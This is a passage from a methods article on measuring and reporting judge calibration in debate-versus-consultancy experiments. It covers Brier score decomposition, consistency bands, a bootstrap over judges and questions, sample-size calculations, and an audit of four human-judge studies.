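Readers also need to know how far from the diagonal a perfectly calibrated judge would land by chance, which a simulation can estimate. The simulation marks each judgment right with a probability equal to the stated confidence, so the simulated judge is calibrated by construction. It then redraws the curve, repeats the process a thousand times, and shades the region that holds the middle 90% of the simulated curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this region a consistency band. In the invented data, judges who said 85% were right on 14 of 20 judgments, or 70%. A calibrated judge would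 get 14 or fewer right about 7% of the time, so this 15-point gap lies just inside the band.

A confidence band, by contrast, surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true curve may lie. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with nearly the same title, uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal. Both kinds of band assume that the judgments are independent, so they should be wider when a few people supply most of the judgments, as in most debate experiments.

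### The numbers beside the curve

A results table should show accuracy, reliability, resolution and the flat-report comparison side by side for each protocol. The row for the 80 invented judgments would be as follows.

| Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score | Flat-report score | Difference | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 0.1775 | 0.1875 | −0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

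The judges' varying reports scored 0.01 better than the flat report because resolution outweighs reliability. With these counts, a perfectly calibrated judge would average 0.0105 on reliability, so these 80 judgments give no sign of miscalibration. The paper should print that average next to the measured reliability.

The fitted curve gives slightly smaller values, 0.0085 for reliability and 0.0185 for resolution, because merging removes reversals that the binned formula includes. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that their versions of reliability and resolution are never negative and always add up exactly to the total score.

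Their rain forecasts show why it is useful to report reliability and resolution separately. A leading weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast would have scored. Yet their resolution was 0.044, higher than that of two of the three competing methods, while their reliability was a poor 0.066. The forecasts separated wet days from dry ones fairly well but attached the wrong probabilities. Someone who saw only the Brier score would have discarded the forecasts instead of recalibrating them.

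A calibration curve alone is not enough to rank two protocols. *A User-Focused Approach* compared three forecasting systems, and its calibration plots did not show clearly which of two was better overall, even alongside plots of how well they detected events. A score such as the Brier score gives an overall ranking, and its components explain that ranking.

Researchers should compare protocols at equal coverage, for example by taking the 65% of judgments with the highest confidence under each. If the cutoff falls within a group of judgments with the same confidence, researchers should use the group's average accuracy for the judgments included from that group.

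The accuracy and number of the most confident judgments should be reported separately. Michael and colleagues report that judges who were at least 95% confident in human debates were right 88% of the time. If that figure covers half of the 154 debates, its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the judges could have been almost perfectly calibrated. If it covers a tenth, it is too uncertain to be very informative. Perfect accuracy in a small group is especially misleading, since even 20 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 86%.

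### A bootstrap over judges and questions

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that judgments are independent. In these experiments they aren't, because the same person judges many sessions and different judges get the same questions. A person who is overconfident once will probably be overconfident again, and if the story makes the wrong answer to a question unusually easy to defend, every judge who gets that question is likely to go wrong.

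Michael and colleagues checked how much the repetition mattered for accuracy. Their first test, which ignored it, gave p = 0.04 for the gap between human debate and human consultancy. A model that allowed for differences between judges gave p = 0.0487, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. They did not publish a similar check for ECE.

A bootstrap can cover every number in the report at once. It imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the judges and questions at hand. With Khan and colleagues' 21 judges and 47 questions it would go like this:

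1. List every final judgment with its judge, question, protocol, stated confidence and outcome, and note whether the consultant was right.
2. Draw 21 judges at random from the 21, putting each one back after the draw. Some come up two or three times and others not at all.
3. Draw 47 questions from the 47 in the same way.
4. Weight each judgment by the number of times its judge came up multiplied by the number of times its question came up. A judgment by a judge drawn twice, on a question drawn three times, counts six times.
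5. Recompute everything from these weighted judgments, including the even split between right and wrong consultants, the fitted curve and the surest 65%. Record the difference between debate and consultancy for each score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval to print.

Each draw covers both protocols because the same people judged both. If a draw leaves out a careless judge, it leaves out both that judge's debates and consultancies, so the difference between protocols changes less than either score does. When several questions are about the same story, as in Michael and colleagues' study, step 3 should draw whole stories.

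This bootstrap has two weaknesses. First, when judgments are independent, multiplying the two counts makes the interval up to 1.7 times too wide. Researchers can correct for this by running three simpler bootstraps, the first resampling only judges, the second only questions and the third single judgments. They then add the variances from the first two and subtract the variance from the third. Second, intervals based on only about 20 judges tend to be somewhat too narrow.

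### How many judgments it takes

Suppose judges who report about 90% are right 90% of the time, and researchers want to measure that accuracy to within five points. For a 95% interval they need

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

judgments in that bin alone. The whole human debate arm of Michael and colleagues has 154 judgments. If a fifth of them fell in the bin, the uncertainty would be more than ten points either way, enough to hide the difference between a well-calibrated judge and a seriously overconfident one.

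Researchers need many more judgments when the ratings are spread across several bins or the same judges give repeated judgments. In Carro and colleagues' science debates, about 28% of the judgments had ratings of 85 or more. If the bin of interest held the same share, researchers would need about 500 judgments per protocol. Comparing two protocols takes even more judgments because both accuracy estimates are uncertain. Measuring the difference in accuracy between two such bins to within five points requires about 277 judgments in each bin.

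The required number of judgments rises further when judges contribute more than one each. If each judge contributes eight judgments to the bin, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 138 becomes about 235. More sessions with the same judges soon add little. At that correlation, 19 judges can never supply more information than 190 independent judgments, however many judgments they make, whereas new judges always add some.

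These sample sizes are practical. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes each, so judging 500 sessions would take about 92 hours per protocol. Expert human debaters would cost far more, which helps explain why Michael and colleagues didn't run more sessions.

### An audit of the human studies

Four experiments compared debate with consultancy using human judges. Liu and colleagues did not test consultancy, so most of the list does not apply to their experiment with detective stories.

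| Step | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Probabilities, with a scoring rule | Probabilities, limited to 5–95% | 0–100 rating | 0–100 rating |
| Confidence before and after | Yes, and on every turn | After only | Yes | Yes |
| Arm with no advocate | No | Yes, on other questions | No | No |
| Judges | Changing pool, consultancies added later | Same 21 people throughout | 51 of the 68 consultancy judges also judged debates | Different people in each group |
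| Balance of right and wrong consultants | Random, accuracy split | Random, reweighted to half | Random, split with counts | Each question run for both answers |
| Reports on the curve | All turns pooled | Final | Initial and final, on separate curves | Accuracy by threshold, for debate |
| Main score for confidence | ECE | Brier score; accuracy against coverage | Brier score | Accuracy against coverage |
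| Repeated judges | Modelled for accuracy | Spread across judges and questions plotted | Modelled for accuracy | One debate per person |

No study does everything on the list, but every step except reporting reliability and resolution separately appears in some form in at least one study. Khan and colleagues come closest in how they handle the data. They computed each judge's consultancy accuracy as the average of the judge's accuracy with right consultants and with wrong ones, because some judges happened to get more wrong consultants than others. Their plots by judge also show a pattern that a single average would hide: judges differed much more after consultancies than after debates, mainly because of the sessions in which the consultant was wrong.

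The gap that matters most for calibration is in the last row. Where researchers allowed for repeated judges, they did so for accuracy. Michael and colleagues' ECE figures and Rahman and colleagues' Brier scores have no intervals, yet both groups base their claim that debate improves calibration on these figures.

### A specimen report

Published counts and scores are enough to fill in much of the list for Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

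| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 51, picked from the consultancy judges | 68 |
| Final judgments | 448 | 448 |
| Accuracy before the session | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy after the session | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy, consultants reweighted to half right | – | 60.7% |
| Accuracy when the consultant was right / wrong | – | 83.9% / 37.4% |
| Accuracy when the judge agreed / disagreed | – | 56.0% / 71.1% |
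| Brier score after the session | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Flat-report score | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Brier score minus flat report | +0.021 | +0.095 |
| Reliability and resolution | Requires individual ratings | Requires individual ratings |
| Accuracy and size of the surest half | Requires individual ratings | Requires individual ratings |
| Bootstrap interval for each difference | Requires individual ratings | Requires individual ratings |

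After reweighting, accuracy is 9.4 points higher in debate than in consultancy. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 15 points. The true interval is probably wider, because the average judge saw nearly nine debates and one judge's results may be correlated. Neither interval accounts for possible bias from how the debate judges were selected.

The missing rows would distinguish better calibration from better accuracy. Rahman and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone can compute these rows without running another session. The most informative single addition would be the average rating under each protocol.

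### Does a long list invite selective reporting?

A researcher who computes ten scores can put the most favourable one in the abstract. If the ten were independent and debate had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is about 40%. The scores in these experiments overlap, so the chance is lower, but selective reporting is still a risk. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy, Brier scores, shifts in confidence towards the truth, the share of judges whose beliefs improved, the share who changed their answer, and the rates of harmful and beneficial changes at three levels of starting confidence. Debate did better on most of these measures. They also report that, at the highest level of starting confidence, consultancy corrected more wrong answers than debate (41.9% against 33.3%), though this difference could be due to chance.

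Printing fewer scores would make the problem worse. A team that publishes only ECE has chosen that score, the number of bins and the turns to include, and readers cannot see what the alternatives would have shown. A protocol can also get a perfect ECE with uninformative confidence reports, as Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation. A fixed list of scores removes most of the team's freedom to choose what to report. The parts of the Brier score must add up to the total, so a team that prints all of them cannot improve one without changing another part or the total. The fitted curve removes the choice of bins.

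Naming the main score in advance prevents a team from choosing which score to put in the abstract after seeing the results. The other scores then help explain the main result, and a surprising one becomes a hypothesis for the next experiment. This protects readers only if the team chose the score before it knew how the scores would compare. A team that has run several pilots may already know which score favours debate, and can register that one without feeling it has done anything wrong.

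Publishing pilot results lets readers check whether the main result was an exception. Khan and colleagues ran seven pilot rounds with human judges before their main test, varying the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments. They kept the final 47 questions out of the pilots and reported accuracy for every round. Debate beat consultancy in each round that included both, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, so the main result was not the only favourable one of the eight rounds. They also plotted calibration for all 3,315 judgments from the pilots and main test combined, and found results comparable to those of the main test alone.
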